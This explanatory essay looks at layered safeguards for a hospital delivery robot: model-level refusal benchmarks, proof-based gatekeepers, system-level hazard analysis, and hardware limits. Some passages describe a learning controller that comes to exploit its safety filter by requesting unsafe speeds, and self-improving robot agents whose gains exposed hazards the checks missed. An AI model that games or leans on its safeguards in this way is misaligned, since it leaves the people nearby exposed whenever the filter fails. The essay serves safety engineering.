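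*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls from the model that moves the robot and requests human help when uncertain. Outside developers can also use the newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which Google released as open source in November, according to *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (EconoTimes, 2026).

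The division isn't strict, because the reasoning model can also detect people and stop the robot if they come too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in its models is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The company compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. The safeguards cover each other's gaps only if they fail for different reasons, so a model that both steers the robot and watches for people can't replace the hospital's light curtain.

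The developer also leaves much of the responsibility with the user. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the July reasoning model, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare. That seems to exclude delivering urgent medicine. *ARC* notes that a good score on ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site. The hospital has to decide that itself and enforce it with something like a signed mission.

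### Proofs, world models and whole systems

Some researchers want the layer in front of the actuator to do much more than limit force. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed hardware that would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it met a specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small, simple program can check it. Nobody would have to trust or understand the AI that found the proof, and even a very capable AI couldn't produce a valid proof of something false.

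Proofs are an attractive way to enforce a speed limit. The model could submit a complex movement with a proof that no joint exceeds its limit, and the drive would accept only movements with valid proofs. But a proof that a medicine is right for a patient would need a premise about what the patient needs, and if that premise were false, the proof would be useless even if it were valid.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework with a specification of acceptable outcomes, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. A gatekeeper built this way might let the storeroom arm move only if the calculated probability of hitting someone was below one in a million. The strongest reason for this approach is that it puts the assumptions in writing. An expert can inspect a claim that people walk at no more than 1.6 meters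 per second, but can't easily find the corresponding assumption inside a neural network.

Andrew Dickson replied in a 2024 essay that a proof covers only the symbols in a model, not the physical world. Engineers can't measure all the starting conditions, and many of the most worrying harms involve systems, such as human biology, that nobody can model precisely. A proof about one robot also doesn't carry over to another with worn brakes, so someone has to keep inspecting the hardware. AI has since become much better at finding formal proofs, but that doesn't provide the missing measurements.

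In a proof about stopping distances, an imprecise model seems good enough if its errors are on the safe side, because engineers can measure the worst case and add a margin. The stairwell calculation, for example, works without an exact description of the floor, as long as the real braking is at least as good as assumed. This argument is much less convincing for a prescription, because there is no obvious margin to add to a doctor's intention.

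RoboGuard is a small example of both the usefulness and the limits of proof. Its map serves as a model of the world, and it has a specification in temporal logic and a program that enforces that specification. The proof about the program is useful, but the researchers traced the failures to missing or unsuitable rules. The remaining problem is therefore in the specification, where people can at least look for it.

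Young, who argued that no specification fully captures harm, favors simple physical bounds because hardware can establish what an AI "can't" do, while software is an attempt to define what it "should" do. Young also proves that a simplified form of checking one's own interpretation of a set of rules is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and concludes that systems making such judgments quickly must rely on shortcuts. But this result concerns the hardest cases. SafeGate checks plans with Z3, a standard solver for similar constraint problems, and a delivery with ten steps may be easy to check completely. The many ways software can fail are a stronger argument for hardware bounds.

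Nancy Leveson, who helped investigate the Therac-25 accidents, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including operators, procedures and management, rather than of any single component, and that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. The Airbus accident at Warsaw is an example. Leveson's method, STPA, starts with the possible losses and asks how each control action could contribute to them. An action can be dangerous if the system takes it wrongly, takes it too early or too late, stops it too soon, or never takes it.

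An example of the last possibility is the medicine left on the hospital's pharmacy desk, which an engineer who began with the motor drive might never consider. The analysis complements the engineering. The hospital still has to buy individual components, and it can use the analysis to identify which gates it needs and which hazards no gate will cover.

Feng and colleagues want both a well-aligned model and firm hardware limits. They propose adding "action-feasibility alignment" to the model's usual instruction training, so that it also checks its plans against physical constraints. A planner that takes the arm's limits into account will trigger fewer needless stops. They also want developers to test the model and hardware limits together in settings where the system's actions change what happens next.

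Using both the model and the actuator for checks is the most sensible of these positions, but it doesn't settle which check goes where, and connecting the layers can weaken their independence. A one-way connection, where the gate can send its limits to the model but the model can't change them, avoids most of that danger.

### Relying on the gate

A strong gate could tempt a developer to accept a weaker model. A small model that runs on the robot is cheaper and responds faster, and if a light curtain prevents injuries with either model, the smaller one's poorer judgment won't show up in the injury record. It would show up in errors the gate can't detect. Suppose a good model delivers the wrong package once in 10,000 trips and a cheaper one five times. At 200 deliveries a day, that is about 7 wrong deliveries a year compared with about 37, even if neither robot's movements ever injure anyone.

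If the gate fully covers a hazard, engineers can rely on it and have little reason to add a second safeguard in the model. The Simplex architecture is meant to let them use unverified software. Relying on the gate becomes dangerous when they also trust it with hazards it doesn't cover.

A gate can also hide upstream errors, as the Therac-20's protective circuits hid the software error that killed patients on the Therac-25. There is no good measurement of how often this happens with robots. A buyer can guard against it by asking for the model's simulation results with the gate off, and by counting every intervention as a model error. As Pandya and colleagues note, a strong guardrail has to intervene often when the model behind it is weak, so frequent interventions are a warning sign.

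A controller that learns by trial and error could come to rely on its filter as well. Suppose a filter limits the arm's approach speed to 0.6 meters per second, and training rewards only the number of packages moved. A request for 0.7 and a request for 5 both produce 0.6 and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the smaller request. If the filter later fails, or overestimates the distance to a person, the larger request is far more dangerous.

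Engineers can subtract a penalty for each correction:

reward = task reward − λ × (requested speed − permitted speed)²

The request for 0.7 now incurs a penalty of 0.01λ and the request for 5 a penalty of 19.36λ, so the controller learns to stay near the limit by itself. If λ is too large, the controller may avoid approaching anything. Training without the filter also carries a risk, because the filter can later push the arm into positions the controller never encountered in training, as happened with AEGIS. A reasonable compromise is to train with the filter and the penalty, then test in simulation without the filter.

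The studies of filters for the robot model π0.5 don't show whether such reliance develops in practice, because the researchers added the filters to a finished model. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) gives indirect evidence of a related problem. Its robot agents improved the instructions and software around their own model, and a gate accepted only facts reported by the robot's tools. All seven unsafe episodes in the final tests came from improved versions. In each, the rear of the right finger made contact first. That part sits 12 millimeters below the tip when the gripper points straight down, but the tools reported only the tip, so the agents couldn't learn how close the rest of the finger was.

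Some of the comparison versions attempted fewer grasps, which may partly explain why they had no unsafe episodes. Still, the result suggests that making a robot better at its task can expose hazards its checks don't measure. The hospital should therefore review its gates when the model improves as well as when it gets worse.

### Matching hazards to layers

The following assignment puts each check as close to the motor as its evidence allows. The last column lists a case that would still get through:

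| Hazard | Layer that can detect it | Evidence it needs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess force | Motor drive or safety controller | Motor current or a force sensor, and a limit suited to the body part and the object in the gripper | Scissors that injure someone at a permitted force |
| Entry to a forbidden area | Safety controller | A position measurement that the model can't alter, and a correct map of the zones | Entry to a dangerous area that nobody marked |
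| Wrong destination | Authorization gate between planner and controller | A signed mission, a reliable position and correct room labels | A signed mission that names the wrong station |
| Wrong medicine: the package doesn't match the order | Authorization gate with a barcode reader | The order and a trustworthy barcode | The wrong tablets in a correctly labeled box |
| Wrong medicine: the order is mistaken | Language model that alerts a pharmacist, who decides | The diagnosis, allergies and other prescriptions | A mistaken order that suits the patient's record |
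| Omitted action | Ordering system that alerts a person | Open orders with deadlines, and confirmation of each delivery | Medicine that nobody ordered |
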